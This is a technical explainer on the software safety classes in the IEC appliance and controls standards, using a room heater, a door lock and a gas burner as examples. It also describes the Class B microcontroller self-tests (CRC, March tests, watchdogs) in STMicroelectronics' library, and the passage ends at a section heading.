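# Software classes in appliance safety standards and robots that run learned policies

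## How appliance controls are made safe and what counts as a fault

Many household appliances contain a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip that reads sensors and switches heaters, motors and valves. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set safety rules for its software. IEC 60335-1 covers household appliances as complete products, and IEC 60730-1 covers the automatic controls inside them. Both standards sort software into Class A, Class B and Class C by how much safety depends on it, and software in the two higher classes, B and C, must test its own microcontroller for faults.

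A control can cause harm even when it runs exactly as its makers built it. A heater can overheat because of a mistake in its program even if its chip works, and a household robot that runs a neural network can set a plastic bowl on a hot hob while all its electronics work. Which harms the software classes address depends on what the standards count as a fault. A plain electric heater is enough to explain most of this.

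### The two standards

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, applies to appliances rated at up to 250 V on a single-phase supply and up to 480 V otherwise, including battery-operated ones. It also covers appliances that lay people use in shops, in light industry and on farms. It excludes industrial machines, medical equipment, power tools and computers, and an amendment of October 2025 added light fittings to the exclusions. It generally does not cover children playing with an appliance, or people who cannot use it safely without supervision or instruction.

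Part 1 contains the general requirements, and a Part 2 for each type of appliance supplements or modifies them. Where a Part 2 adds nothing about a hazard, Part 1 applies unchanged. An appliance that combines functions from different Part 2s has to meet the relevant one for each function, as far as is reasonable. According to the introduction, individual countries may consider applying the standard to products that have no Part 2 and to appliances "designed on new principles", after defining what normal operation is and whether anyone attends the appliance while it runs. A robot that does general housework is an obvious candidate for this approach. The introduction also includes a warning that an appliance that meets the text does not necessarily meet the standard's safety principles if examination and testing reveal other features that impair safety.

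IEC 60730-1 covers individual controls rather than whole appliances. CENELEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2024), the unmodified European adoption of the 2022 sixth edition, applies to controls that respond to temperature, pressure, humidity, flow, time and similar quantities. Separate Part 2s cover particular types of control, including temperature-sensing controls and electrically operated water valves. The sixth edition distinguishes inherent safety, which requires that the control itself not give anyone a shock or start a fire, from functional safety, which requires that a control people rely on for protection work when needed.

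Annex H of IEC 60730-1 contains the functional safety requirements, including those for software, but a reference to "Annex H" is ambiguous without the edition. In the fifth edition, consolidated with its amendments in IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2020), the annex was titled "Requirements for electronic controls" and included the table of component faults that testers simulate. The 2022 edition moved that table to Clause 13 of the main text and kept the annex for functional safety.

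Annex R of the appliance standard grew out of Annex H of the controls standard. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005) reproduces the fourth edition of IEC 60335-1 with its 2004 amendment. In that version, Annex R is a single page, consisting almost entirely of instructions to apply clauses of Annex H with certain words replaced. One replacement changed the requirement for detecting faults. Annex H at the time required a control to respond to a detected fault as its maker had declared. Annex R instead required the software to detect the fault before the appliance broke the conditions of Clause 19.13, which rule out flames and molten metal, among other things. A control may go into many different products, so its maker can declare only what the control does, while the appliance maker is responsible for hazards such as fire.

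By 2020 Annex R had grown to about fourteen pages, with its own tables of fault conditions and design methods. The 2025 amendment added a table on partitioning, the division of software into modules with defined interfaces so that one part cannot disturb another. Under the 2004 text, using a control that already complies with IEC 60730 does not exempt an appliance from the standard's tests with electrical disturbances. In Europe, manufacturers and importers must also show that their products meet the Low Voltage Directive and the Machinery Directive. *Annex R for household appliances*, a course description from the Swedish research institute RISE, presents the annex in the context of these directives.

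### One heater, one fault at a time

In an electric room heater, a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature, sits in the stream of air. The microcontroller measures the voltage across it, converts the reading to a temperature and compares it with the one the user chose. If the air is too cold, the program raises the voltage on one of the chip's output pins. A transistor uses that weak signal to switch on a current through the coil of a relay, which closes the relay's contacts and lets mains current flow through the heating element. When the air is warm enough, the program lowers the pin's voltage and the contacts open.

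Holding the temperature is a control function, a task that an appliance's control carries out. The main hazard, or possible source of harm, is fire. If the relay stays closed while a towel covers the grille, the element keeps heating. So the manufacturer adds a thermal cut-out. This can be a small disc, wired in series with the element, made of two bonded metals that expand at different rates. It snaps open at a fixed high temperature without software. In the definitions that Department of Standards Malaysia reproduces, a thermostat keeps a temperature between limits during normal operation, while a thermal cut-out acts during abnormal operation and the user cannot change its setting. The cut-out performs a protective function, which is a control function whose purpose is to prevent a hazard. In machine standards, the same thing is called a safety function.

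A program can also act protectively. If the thermistor's wire breaks, the reading jumps to a value that no room could produce, and a well-written program opens the relay, keeps it open and shows an error code. The heater is then in its safe state, the condition a control enters when it finds a fault, usually with the heater, motor or valve switched off. It is as important that the appliance stays off as that it switches off. Some cut-outs close again by themselves once the appliance has cooled, and the 2004 text requires that moving parts cause no hazard when this happens unexpectedly. Its examples are food mixers and wringers, where a motor that restarts on its own could catch a hand.

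Clause 19 of that edition obliges the test house to break the heater on purpose. In one test the engineer short-circuits the control that limits the temperature in ordinary use, so that the element stays on. If the appliance has several such controls, they get the same treatment in turn. For electronic circuits there is a list of faults to consider:

- a short circuit across insulation whose spacing falls below the required distances;
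- an open circuit at the terminals of any component;
- a short circuit of a capacitor, unless it meets its own component standard;
- a short circuit between two terminals of an electronic component other than an integrated circuit;
- a triac, an electronic switch for alternating current, that conducts in one direction only;
- the failure of an integrated circuit.

The last item covers the microcontroller, which counts as an integrated circuit. The tester does not need to know what broke inside the chip, but considers every possible output signal except those shown to be unlikely. For the heater, the worst is a pin output that holds the relay closed permanently.

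The tester applies these faults one at a time, and counts any further damage that follows as part of the same fault. Throughout, the appliance must not emit flames, molten metal, or hazardous amounts of poisonous or ignitable gas. The wooden walls and floor of the test corner may get no more than 150 °C hotter than the surrounding air. The appliance must also avoid any "dangerous malfunction", which the standard defines as unintended operation that may impair safety. The fuse or breaker in the house wiring does not count as protection.

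Our heater passes because the disc cut-out opens and the element goes cold whatever the output pin does, so only comfort depends on the program. The microcontroller's circuit may also be exempt from the list of faults, because the 2004 text excludes low-power circuits (those that can deliver no more than 15 W after five seconds) as long as protection does not rely on them.

Now suppose the manufacturer leaves out the disc to save money and writes the upper limit into the program. The circuit becomes a protective electronic circuit, one that prevents a hazardous situation under abnormal conditions, and the exemption no longer applies. The tester must also repeat the relevant test with a single fault in the protective circuit. Electronic Design's *The Impact of EN 60335 on Electrical Appliance Safety* describes this as a break with past practice, because a failure in the electronics together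 with another fault elsewhere makes "effectively two faults". Its example of an electronics fault is a coin-cell battery that nobody remembered to replace. In the heater without the disc, one chip controls both the thermostat and the upper limit, so a single stuck pin disables both. The manufacturer has to either put back an independent device or add a second way of cutting the current, together with software that detects the chip's failure in time.

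Testers can otherwise stop at one fault because two independent faults are unlikely to occur together. Suppose the relay and the cut-out each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, independently of each other. The chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. The risk grows as the appliance ages, because the cut-out can fail without anyone noticing. After ten years, the chance that it has already failed is about one in a hundred, so the chance that the relay fails in the eleventh year with the cut-out already dead is about one in a hundred thousand. Regular checks of the protective part reduce this risk, which is much of the case for self-tests. The calculation holds only if the failures happen independently and by chance.

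### Random and systematic faults

Appliance safety long depended on bimetal thermostats, switches and relays. Test houses operated them for many thousands of cycles and measured how far their switching temperatures drifted. Microcontrollers and firmware then introduced "systematic and random failure modes" that these methods could not adequately address. *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, gives this history as the background to Annex H.

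A random hardware fault is a physical failure that appears at an unpredictable time in a part that was sound when made. For example, the cheaper heater might store its upper limit, 60 °C, as a binary number in memory. If the memory cell for the bit worth 64 broke and stayed at 1 whatever the processor wrote to it, which engineers call a stuck-at fault, the stored limit would become 124 °C. The program would still make its comparison correctly, but with the wrong limit. Another heater from the same production run would work as before.

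A systematic fault is an error in specification, design or code that is present in every copy and recurs whenever the conditions are the same. For example, a programmer might count the seconds since switch-on in a 16-bit counter, which runs up to 65,535 and then returns to zero. The program reads the thermistor every ten seconds. After each reading it adds ten to the count and stores the result, in a larger variable, as the time of the next reading. This works for a little over eighteen hours. After the reading at 65,530, the next is due at 65,540, which the counter never reaches. The program takes no more readings and the relay stays as it was, so if it was closed, the element stays on. Every heater of that model does the same after eighteen hours of use, and a check of its processor, memory and clock would find nothing wrong.

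All software errors belong to this second group because software does not wear out. A program's instructions are the same on its millionth run as on its first. If a failed memory cell changes an instruction, the fault is in the memory. An error that appears after three years in a customer's kitchen was there when the heater left the factory, and it looks random only because the conditions that trigger it took three years to occur.

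The arithmetic above does not apply here, because the first fault is already present in every unit sold, so there is no small yearly chance to multiply. A second microcontroller running the same program offers no protection, because if the two start together, they stop reading the thermistor in the same second. The bimetal disc would still help because it responds to heat whatever the cause, but it protects only against heat.

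An Annex H evaluation therefore handles hardware failures and software errors differently. For hardware failures, according to Intertek, the manufacturer prepares a failure modes and effects analysis, which sets out how each component can fail and what would follow, and the test house inserts faults to check it. For software errors, the evaluation mostly covers the development process: the specification, architecture, tests and version control. Such a review makes mistakes less likely but doesn't show that none remain. Intertek also points out that IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. Unless the standard for the end product requires one or clearly identifies the safety functions, someone has to decide separately what the control is supposed to prevent.

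The class definitions reflect the same division. *Software Classes*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, describes Class B software as code intended to prevent hazards when a fault "other than a software Fault" occurs in the appliance.

Errors are harder to classify in a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor data and instructions into robot actions. The network calculates its output using a great many stored numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Engineers collect examples, such as recordings of people guiding a robot's arm through a task, and a training program adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's output comes close to the recorded movements. Every robot of the model then gets the same weights. An inspector can find the line in the heater's program that opens the relay, but the weights contain no such line for handling a pan of hot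 oil. The network may select a dangerous movement even when every calculation is correct. Like a systematic fault, this error is present in every copy and tends to recur under similar conditions. But there may be no programming mistake behind it, and the movement may not contradict anything in the specification. Engineers in automated driving call such a case a functional insufficiency.

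## Choosing the class for a thermostat, a door lock and a gas burner

Before an Annex H evaluation, the manufacturer has to decide which control functions people rely on for safety, and what else would protect them if a function failed. The software class records that decision and determines which faults the software has to detect. In the 2022 edition of IEC 60730-1, it also affects which electrical disturbance tests apply to the control.

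### Older and newer definitions

Microchip gives Annex H's older definitions of the classes, numbered H.2.21.1 to H.2.21.3 in the third edition of 1999. Texas Instruments' *Overview of IEC 60730 and UL 1998 Classifications* (2023) gives the newer definitions, numbered H.2.22.1 to H.2.22.3.

| Class | Older wording | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Functions that nobody is meant to rely on for the safety of the equipment | The same, for the safety of the "application" |
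| B | Code that prevents hazards when something other than the software develops a fault | Functions that prevent an unsafe state of the appliance, and whose own failure does not lead directly to a hazardous situation |
| C | Code that prevents hazards with no help from other protective devices | Functions that prevent special hazards such as explosion, or that could directly cause a hazard by failing |

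In the older definition of Class B, the phrase "other than a software fault" describes the fault that the code guards against, such as a broken thermistor wire. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that errors in the code itself are harmless. The newer definition is based on what happens if the protective function fails.

The two wordings can differ in practice. Suppose a second chip in the room heater enforces an upper temperature limit, and the thermostat program freezes after eighteen hours because of the counter error described above. Under the older wording, whether code catches another program's error doesn't affect whether it is Class B. Under the newer wording, the limit has to prevent the unsafe state whatever caused it. Neither wording adds a test that would find the counter error.

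The older definitions of Classes B and C also describe software, while the newer ones describe control functions. Software gets its class from the function it carries out.

### The test in subclause 22.46

In February 2007 the IEC committee for household appliances issued an interpretation sheet on subclause 22.46 of the fourth edition of IEC 60335-1. Software in a protective electronic circuit has to be Class B or Class C. It is Class B if its failure would cause a hazard only when the appliance has another fault, and Class C if its failure alone would cause a hazard. Class A is software for functional purposes.

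To check the choice, the assessor considers whether failure of the function that the software controls could cause a dangerous malfunction, electric shock, fire, or a mechanical or other hazard. Nobody has to find an error in the code or estimate how likely one is. In practice the test has three steps:

1. Take one control function and decide whether the appliance relies on it to prevent a hazard. If not, it is Class A.
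2. Suppose that the function fails in the worst possible way while everything else works. If this causes a hazard, it is Class C.
3. Otherwise, suppose that something else in the appliance has failed too. If the combination causes a hazard, it is Class B.

**The thermostat.** At worst, the software thermostat in the room heater with a bimetal cut-out can hold the relay closed, and the element heats up until the cut-out opens. If the cut-out has also failed, the heater can start a fire, so the third step alone would put the thermostat in Class B. By that reasoning almost every thermostat would be Class B, because most functions become dangerous once their backup fails.

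The heater relies on the cut-out to prevent a fire and on the thermostat only for comfort, so the thermostat is Class A. The Clause 19 test that short-circuits the thermostat follows the same division. Texas Instruments' overview and Renesas' *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*, a product guide from another chip maker, also give room thermostats as an example of Class A.

A washing machine's door lock keeps the door shut while the drum turns. The program measures the drum's speed and withdraws a bolt once the drum has stopped. People rely on this function for safety, so it cannot be Class A. Its worst failure is to release the door during a fast spin.

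The software class depends on the lock's design. In one possible design, a release command also cuts the motor's supply, and a heated bimetal strip holds the bolt for another minute as the strip cools and the drum coasts to a stop. A mistaken command then exposes someone to a moving drum only if the strip has also failed, so the lock software is Class B. In a simpler design, the program drives the bolt directly and nothing else holds it. Someone still has to pull the handle, but opening an unlocked door is ordinary use, not a fault in the appliance. The software is therefore Class C, because its failure alone creates the hazard.

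Texas Instruments and Renesas both list laundry door locks under Class B. But a 2008 European amendment deleted them from the examples in the Class B definition, according to SIST's *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use* (2009), the Slovenian edition of that amendment. This was probably because the example seemed to put all laundry door locks in Class B, when the class depends on the machine.

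A gas burner control opens the gas valve, produces a spark and checks for a flame. If no flame appears within a few seconds, or if the flame later goes out, the control has to close the valve. Its worst failure is to leave the valve open with no flame, so that gas collects until something ignites it. This can happen even if nothing else in the appliance is faulty, so the second step gives Class C. The newer definition also gives Class C, because it lists explosion as a special hazard.

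Some functions of the burner's electronics may fall below Class C. *EN 14459:2015*, a European standard for the controls of gas and oil burners, gives methods for classifying individual function blocks. Its annexes include a worked risk assessment and an overview of the hazards that control functions handle in such appliances. A block that only displays the water temperature could be Class A even if it shares a circuit board with the gas valve's control.

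### How a change of design changes the class

The class of the heater's software depends heavily on the rest of the design. The cheaper version has its upper temperature limit in the thermostat's program instead of a cut-out, so a single failure can cause a fire and the software is Class C. The code that holds the temperature may be the same as in the version with a cut-out, but it now shares a program, a chip and a relay with the protection, and an error in it can disable the protection.

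Alternatively, the manufacturer could put the limit on a second microcontroller with its own thermistor and a relay in series with the existing one. The thermostat still controls the element if the limit software fails, and the limit software opens its relay if the thermostat fails. A fire requires both failures, so the limit is Class B and the thermostat is Class A again.

The number of failures needed to cause harm does not always determine the class. Texas Instruments lists an ordinary thermal cut-out under Class B, but a cut-out for a closed water heater under Class C. In both appliances a working thermostat keeps the temperature down, so the cut-out's failure alone harms nobody, and the 2007 test would put both cut-outs in Class B. But a closed tank has no open vent for steam, so the pressure can burst it if the water gets far too hot. The newer definition assigns Class C to functions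 that prevent explosions, however many other parts would have to fail first.

According to Texas Instruments, the class comes from a hazard and risk analysis of the specific control, which weighs the likelihood and consequences of a failure. The only criterion in the 2007 sheet is whether the software's failure needs another fault to become hazardous. UL 60730-2-9, the American standard for temperature controls, has a separate clause for closed water heaters that bases the software class on what the control does. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2019) lists this clause among the 2010 changes.

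A chip therefore has no class of its own. Renesas offers both Class B and Class C sample programs for its RA microcontrollers. A program's "Class B" label indicates which faults it can detect, but the appliance's designer still has to determine whether Class B is enough. Microchip considers Class B the relevant class for most household appliances.

A whole appliance does not have a single class either. In a gas-fired tumble dryer, the display could be Class A, the door switch Class B and the burner control Class C. All three could run on one chip if the designers ensured that the display code could not disturb the rest. The 2007 sheet calls for a new evaluation when a manufacturer changes the software in a way that can influence the tests involving protective circuits.

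### First and second faults

The class also determines how many faults the control must withstand. IEC (2010) added requirements for this to subclause H.27.1 of the controls standard, and the 2022 edition moved fault assessment to Clause 13 and H.13. Intertek gives the version of these requirements for temperature controls.

For a Class B function, the assessor supposes one fault in the control. The permitted reactions include the following:

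- The control enters its safe state, which the standard calls the "defined state", within a reaction time that the manufacturer declares. If someone restarts it with the fault still present, it returns to that state.
- The control continues to work as intended and detects the fault at the next start-up. This option is for controls that do not run permanently.
- The control continues to work as intended.

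For a Class C function, the assessor then adds a second fault. If the control does not run permanently, the second fault occurs only after the control has started up with the first fault present. If the control runs permanently, the second fault occurs 24 hours after the first.

Suppose the electronic cut-out of a closed water heater has two relays in series, each switched by its own transistor. A short circuit in one transistor keeps its relay closed. The other relay still opens when the water gets too hot, so the cut-out would pass as a Class B function even if its software never detected the fault. For Class C, the assessor lets the control start up once and then short-circuits the other transistor. If the start-up routine has not detected the first fault and blocked the heating, neither relay can cut the current. The designer therefore has to add a start-up check of each transistor.

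The numbers of faults are consistent with subclause 22.46. With a Class B function, something else in the appliance also has to fail before anyone is in danger. A Class C function may have no such backup, so the control itself has to provide the second layer of protection.

The 24-hour interval is reasonable because a second independent fault is very unlikely to occur before the control finds the first. Testers can usually stop at one fault for the same reason. If each transistor has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, as assumed earlier for the relay and the cut-out, the chance that both fail that year within 24 hours of each other is 2 × 0.001 × 0.001 ÷ 365, or about one in 180 million.

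The analysis misses some faults even in hardware. Where the safe state depends on a mechanical actuator such as a relay, the control has to test the path up to the switching contacts but not the contacts themselves, so it can miss contacts that have welded together. Assessors also disregard internal faults in the checking circuits.

### Tables R.1 and R.2

Later editions of the appliance standard replaced the class names in subclause 22.46 with references to two tables in Annex R. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2017) gives the wording of the American and Canadian version, which follows edition 5.1 of IEC 60335-1. If an appliance relies on a programmable protective electronic circuit to comply with the standard, its software must contain measures against the faults in Table R.1. Table R.2 applies only where a Part 2 requires it for particular constructions or specific hazards.

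Table R.1 corresponds to Class B and Table R.2 to Class C. In the 2020 edition of IEC 60335-1, their titles are "General fault/error conditions" and "Specific fault/error conditions". Measures that are adequate for Table R.2 also satisfy Table R.1. Software for functional purposes is exempt from both tables, as Class A was. Software used to comply with Clause 11, which limits temperatures in normal use, is also exempt, so neither table applies to the heater's thermostat.

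The new wording also changed who makes the choice. Under the 2007 sheet, manufacturers and test houses examined each design and chose between Class B and Class C. Under the later text, the committee that writes a Part 2 decides whether a type of appliance needs Table R.2; otherwise Table R.1 applies. An appliance with no Part 2, such as a general household robot, would get Table R.1 even if a software failure alone could cause a hazard. But testers still repeat the relevant Clause 19 tests with a fault in the protective circuit, and the heater with one chip and no backup would fail them.

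*Amendment 1*, published in 2025, added the terms "safety-related" and "non-safety-related" software to IEC 60335-1. These terms draw the same distinction as the first step of the test, without using class letters.

### The American classes

UL's *Standard For Software in Programmable Components* (2022), known as UL 1998, covers non-networked embedded software whose failure could cause fire, electric shock or injury. It has two classes. Texas Instruments treats Class 1 as comparable to Class B and Class 2 as comparable to Class C. Class A has no counterpart because the standard does not cover software that cannot cause any of these harms.

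The UL classes do not exactly match the IEC ones. Class 1 covers software sections that reduce the likelihood of a risk associated with the equipment, and Class 2 covers those that reduce special risks, again with explosion as the example. Neither definition depends on whether the software's failure alone would cause a hazard. A gas burner control is plainly Class 2. The heater without a cut-out is harder to place because an ordinary fire is not obviously a special risk. It is Class C under the IEC definition, since a software failure directly causes a fire, but on the UL wording alone someone could argue for Class 1.

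## Class B self-tests on one microcontroller

In the room heater whose upper temperature limit runs on a second microcontroller, the limit program is Class B. Its self-tests have to find a fault in that microcontroller before the thermostat fails too.

Chip makers supply self-tests as libraries of routines that an appliance maker adds to its own program. Suppose the limit chip is an STM32, one of a family of microcontrollers from the European company STMicroelectronics. The company's *Guidelines for obtaining UL/CSA/IEC 60730-1/60335-1 Class B certification* (2023) describes its self-test library, X-CUBE-CLASSB, in detail. This guide mainly covers older versions of the library, and STMicroelectronics publishes a separate guide to version 4 for each series of chips.

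### The faults that Class B software has to detect

The fifth editions of both standards list the parts to test, the faults to look for and the methods that assessors accept (Table H.1 in IEC 60730-1 and Table R.1 in IEC 60335-1). VDE (2025), a German testing institute, reproduces the list in a test report on a similar library from the chip maker NXP, and Texas Instruments gives a shorter version. The last column below refers to the older versions of STMicroelectronics' library.

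| Component | Fault | Usual test | In the library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers (the processor's own small stores for numbers) | Stuck-at | Write patterns and read them back | Yes |
| Program counter (the register with the address of the next instruction) | Stuck-at | Watchdogs and flow monitoring | Yes |
| Interrupts (signals that make the processor pause for an urgent task) | None, or too frequent | Count them against another clock | No |
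| Clock | Wrong frequency | Compare two clocks | Yes |
| Program memory | Any single wrong bit | Checksum or CRC | Yes |
| Working memory | Stuck-at, or short circuits between lines | March test | Yes |
| Addressing and internal data paths | Stuck-at, or wrong address | Memory tests | Indirectly |
| Communication | One or two wrong bits; wrong time or order | Checksums, numbering and time limits | No |
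| Inputs and outputs | Open or short circuit; wrong input selected | Plausibility checks | No |

The library tests the parts that every STM32 has. Interrupts, messages and inputs depend on the appliance, so the appliance maker has to write the tests for them.

### Registers and watchdogs at power-on

When someone plugs in the heater, the library tests the registers, the watchdogs, the program memory, the working memory and the clock, in that order. The limit program starts only after the library has checked that all these tests ran.

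A register test writes a pattern, reads it back and repeats this with every bit flipped. The library in Microchip's *Implementing the Class B Functional Safety Diagnostics Library in Microcontrollers* uses a checkerboard pattern, which for an eight-bit register means writing 01010101 and then 10101010. Each bit must hold both a 0 and a 1, so a bit stuck at either value gives one wrong reading. Neighbouring bits always differ, so the test can also reveal a short circuit between them.

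STMicroelectronics' test checks the general-purpose registers, the flags that record conditions such as whether the last result was zero, and the stack pointers, which mark where the program keeps temporary data. It also loads a series of values into thirteen registers and then checks them together, which can reveal that writing to one register has changed another. Programmers write this code in assembly language because higher-level languages do not give them access to particular registers.

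A watchdog is a timer that resets the chip unless the program restarts the timer before it runs out. If a stuck bit in the program counter sends the processor to the wrong instructions, the program will probably stop restarting the watchdog. The standard does not require a watchdog. Texas Instruments' *CPU Related Faults* (2023) lists a functional test, a periodic self-test and time-slot monitoring (for example, with a watchdog) as acceptable Class B measures for the program counter.

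STM32 chips have two watchdogs. The independent watchdog has its own slow oscillator, so it still works if the main clock stops, and the program cannot switch it off once it is running. The window watchdog runs from the main clock and also resets the chip if the program restarts the watchdog too early, which might happen if the program skipped part of its work. VDE's checklist for the fifth edition of IEC 60730-1 requires time-slot monitoring to respond to both an upper and a lower limit.

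The start-up routine tests the two watchdogs by letting each one reset the chip. After each reset, it reads a register that records the cause. The chip therefore restarts twice before the heater can turn on.

### Finding one changed bit with a CRC

The chip keeps its program in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the program as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. The appliance maker's development tools calculate the correct remainder in advance and store it on the chip, outside the area the test covers.

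The division has no carrying or borrowing, so the chip subtracts one binary number from another by comparing them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the whole program is 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The remainder will have three digits, so the chip first appends three zeros to the program. It then repeatedly places the divisor under the leftmost 1 and subtracts.

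| Number | Divisor, shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1101000 | 1011000 | 0110000 |
| 0110000 | 0101100 | 0011100 |
| 0011100 | 0010110 | 0001010 |
| 0001010 | 0001011 | 0000001 |

The remainder is 001. Now suppose that the second bit of the program changes from 1 to 0, so that the memory holds 1001.

| Number | Divisor, shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1001000 | 1011000 | 0010000 |
| 0010000 | 0010110 | 0000110 |

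The remainder is now 110, which does not match the stored 001, and the test fails.

A CRC detects every single-bit change. Changing one bit is the same as adding a number made of a single 1 followed by zeros, and a divisor with more than one 1 never divides such a number exactly, so the remainder must change. The library's remainder has 32 bits, so if a fault scrambled the program at random, the chance of getting the right remainder would be about one in 4.3 billion.

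Most STM32 chips have a circuit that calculates CRCs. STMicroelectronics' *STM32C5 series UL/CSA/IEC 60730-1/60335-1 self-test library user guide* (2026), which covers version 4 of the library, gives run times on a chip with a 144 MHz clock. Checking 1 KB of program takes 54 microseconds (µs), or 7,754 clock cycles, with this circuit and 185 µs without it.

### Finding a stuck bit with a March test

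Working memory needs a different test because its contents change constantly, so there is no correct remainder to compare with. A March test goes through the memory several times in a fixed order, checking what each cell holds and writing the opposite value. The library's version, called March C-, works as follows on a memory of four bits, numbered 0 to 3.

| Pass | Order | For each bit | Operations |
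|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | Write 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | Check for 0, write 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | Check for 1, write 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 to 0 | Check for 0, write 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 to 0 | Check for 1, write 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 to 0 | Check for 0 | 4 |

That makes 40 operations, or ten for each bit, so a memory of *n* bits needs 10*n*.

Suppose bit 2 is stuck at 1. The first pass writes 0 to every bit, but the memory then holds 0, 0, 1, 0. The second pass finds bits 0 and 1 correct, then reads a 1 instead of a 0 from bit 2, and the test stops at the ninth operation. If bit 2 were stuck at 0, the second pass would find nothing wrong, but the third would read a 0 instead of a 1 at the seventeenth operation.

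Three passes are enough to find stuck bits. The others find faults in which writing to one cell changes another. For example, changing bit 3 from 0 to 1 might also set bit 1 to 1. The second pass misses this fault because bit 1 already holds a 1 when the test reaches bit 3. The fourth pass runs in the opposite direction, so it writes 1 to bit 3 while bit 1 still holds a 0. Two steps later, it reads bit 1 and finds a 1 instead of a 0.

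The library also offers March X, a faster version that leaves out the third and fourth passes and needs only 24 operations for four bits. March X would miss this fault. STMicroelectronics allows it while the appliance runs, but recommends the full March C- at start-up.

March tests can also find addressing faults. The four bits have the binary addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the line for the first digit were stuck at 0, address 10 would lead to the cell at 00. The second pass would write 1 to that cell, then read it again at address 10 and find a 1 instead of the expected 0. In its report on the NXP library, VDE accepts the two memory tests as covering addressing. STMicroelectronics acknowledges that some of its chips lack the methods that the standards recognise for addresses and data paths, and suggests combining indirect tests instead.

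The library works on groups of 32 bits, called words, and writes all the bits of a word at once. This is reasonable because the bits of one word are physically far apart on the chip, so interference is more likely between words than within one. On some older STM32 chips, words with consecutive addresses are not always neighbours, so the test has to follow their physical order.

### Comparing two clocks

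A crystal usually sets the frequency of the main clock. If the crystal vibrates at a multiple or a fraction of its proper frequency, the program runs too fast or too slowly. Detecting this requires a second clock, so the library compares the main clock with the slow oscillator that drives the independent watchdog.

The test counts the ticks of the main clock during eight periods of a slower clock. With a 48 MHz main clock and a 40 kHz slow clock, eight periods last 200 µs and the count should be 9,600. The library accepts any count within 25 per cent of that, from 7,200 to 12,000. A crystal running at half its proper frequency would give a count of 4,800 and fail the test.

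The tolerance is wide because the slow oscillator drifts with temperature. A main clock running 20 per cent slow would therefore pass, and a one-minute time limit in the program would then last 75 seconds. An appliance that needs more accurate timing needs a better reference, such as the mains frequency.

STMicroelectronics timed the start-up checks on an STM32F0, a small chip with a 48 MHz clock. Checking 41 KB of program took 7.2 milliseconds (ms), checking 8 KB of working memory took 4.5 ms, and checking the clock took 1 ms. The total of 12.7 ms is too short for someone turning on a heater to notice.

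### Testing while the heater runs

Parts can also fail after start-up, so the library repeats its tests. It runs them in small steps, by default every 10 ms, because 12 ms of testing at once would hold up the rest of the program.

In each step, a timer interrupt starts a March test on four words of working memory and one neighbouring word on either side. The routine first copies their contents to a buffer, which has its own March test, and restores them afterwards. Other interrupts are delayed during the test because their routines might otherwise read a test pattern instead of a stored value, such as a temperature. In version 4 this delay is at most 9 µs. These run-time tests cover only the variables that matter for safety, and the rest of the working memory is tested only at start-up.

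The main program then carries out the other tests in turn:

1. It tests the general-purpose registers, but not the flags or stack pointers.
2. It looks for damage to a fixed pattern at the edge of the stack, the area for temporary notes. Damage would show that the stack has grown into other data.
3. It compares the clocks.
4. It adds the next 64 bytes of the program to the CRC.
5. It checks that all the earlier steps ran.
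6. It restarts both watchdogs.

The watchdog restart comes last, and STMicroelectronics warns against putting another restart elsewhere in the main loop. A program that restarted the watchdogs from an interrupt could keep them from timing out even after its main part had stopped.

The library stores each safety variable twice, in separate places, with every bit inverted in the second copy. The heater's limit of 60 °C is 00111100 in binary, so the second copy is 11000011. If the bit worth 64 sticks at 1 in the first copy, that copy becomes 01111100 and is no longer the inverse of the second. The program has to compare the two before each use, so it can catch the fault before the next March test. The comparison can also catch a bit changed by a brief electrical disturbance that damages nothing.

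For the fifth step, the library uses two counters. One counts up from zero and the other counts down from its highest value. Suppose a test has the numbers 5 and 7. The main program adds 5 to the first counter before it calls the test, and the test adds 7 when it begins. When the test ends, it subtracts 7 from the second counter, and the main program subtracts 5 after the test returns. The first counter is now up by 12 and the second is down by 12. If a fault made the processor jump into the middle of the test, the first counter would have gone up by only 5, and the two changes would not match. If the processor skipped the test, the changes would match but fall short of the expected 12.

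The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, can defeat this check. To save time, some compilers calculate the final totals in advance and write them into the counters just before the comparison. The check would then pass even if the tests had not run, so STMicroelectronics recommends compiling the start-up file at the lowest optimisation level.

### Interrupts, messages and inputs

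The appliance maker has to write the remaining tests. STMicroelectronics suggests testing interrupts by counting them. If a timer should interrupt the program every millisecond, the interrupt routine can add one to a counter, and the main program can read the counter every 100 ms, timed by a different clock. A count near 100 is normal. A count of zero means the interrupts have stopped, and 5,000 might mean a faulty signal line is triggering them constantly.

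Communication tests matter if the limit chip relies on messages from another chip, such as those that select its temperature limit. Each message can carry a CRC to detect wrong bits and a number that goes up by one each time to detect missing or repeated messages. The limit chip also needs a timeout, because if a wire breaks, no message arrives to be checked.

The usual test for inputs and outputs is a plausibility check, which determines whether a reading makes sense. This easily catches a broken thermistor wire, but a thermistor that has slipped out of the air stream is harder to detect because its reading of 20 °C is still believable. STMicroelectronics therefore suggests checking that the temperature changes after the heating switches on or off. This also tests the output, since a relay that fails to open would keep the air warm.

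The thermistor's signal passes through a multiplexer, a switch inside the chip that selects which pin to read, and a converter that turns the voltage into a number. If the multiplexer selects the wrong pin, the program may read a battery voltage as a temperature. The program can test both parts by measuring a known reference voltage.

### How soon a test has to find a fault

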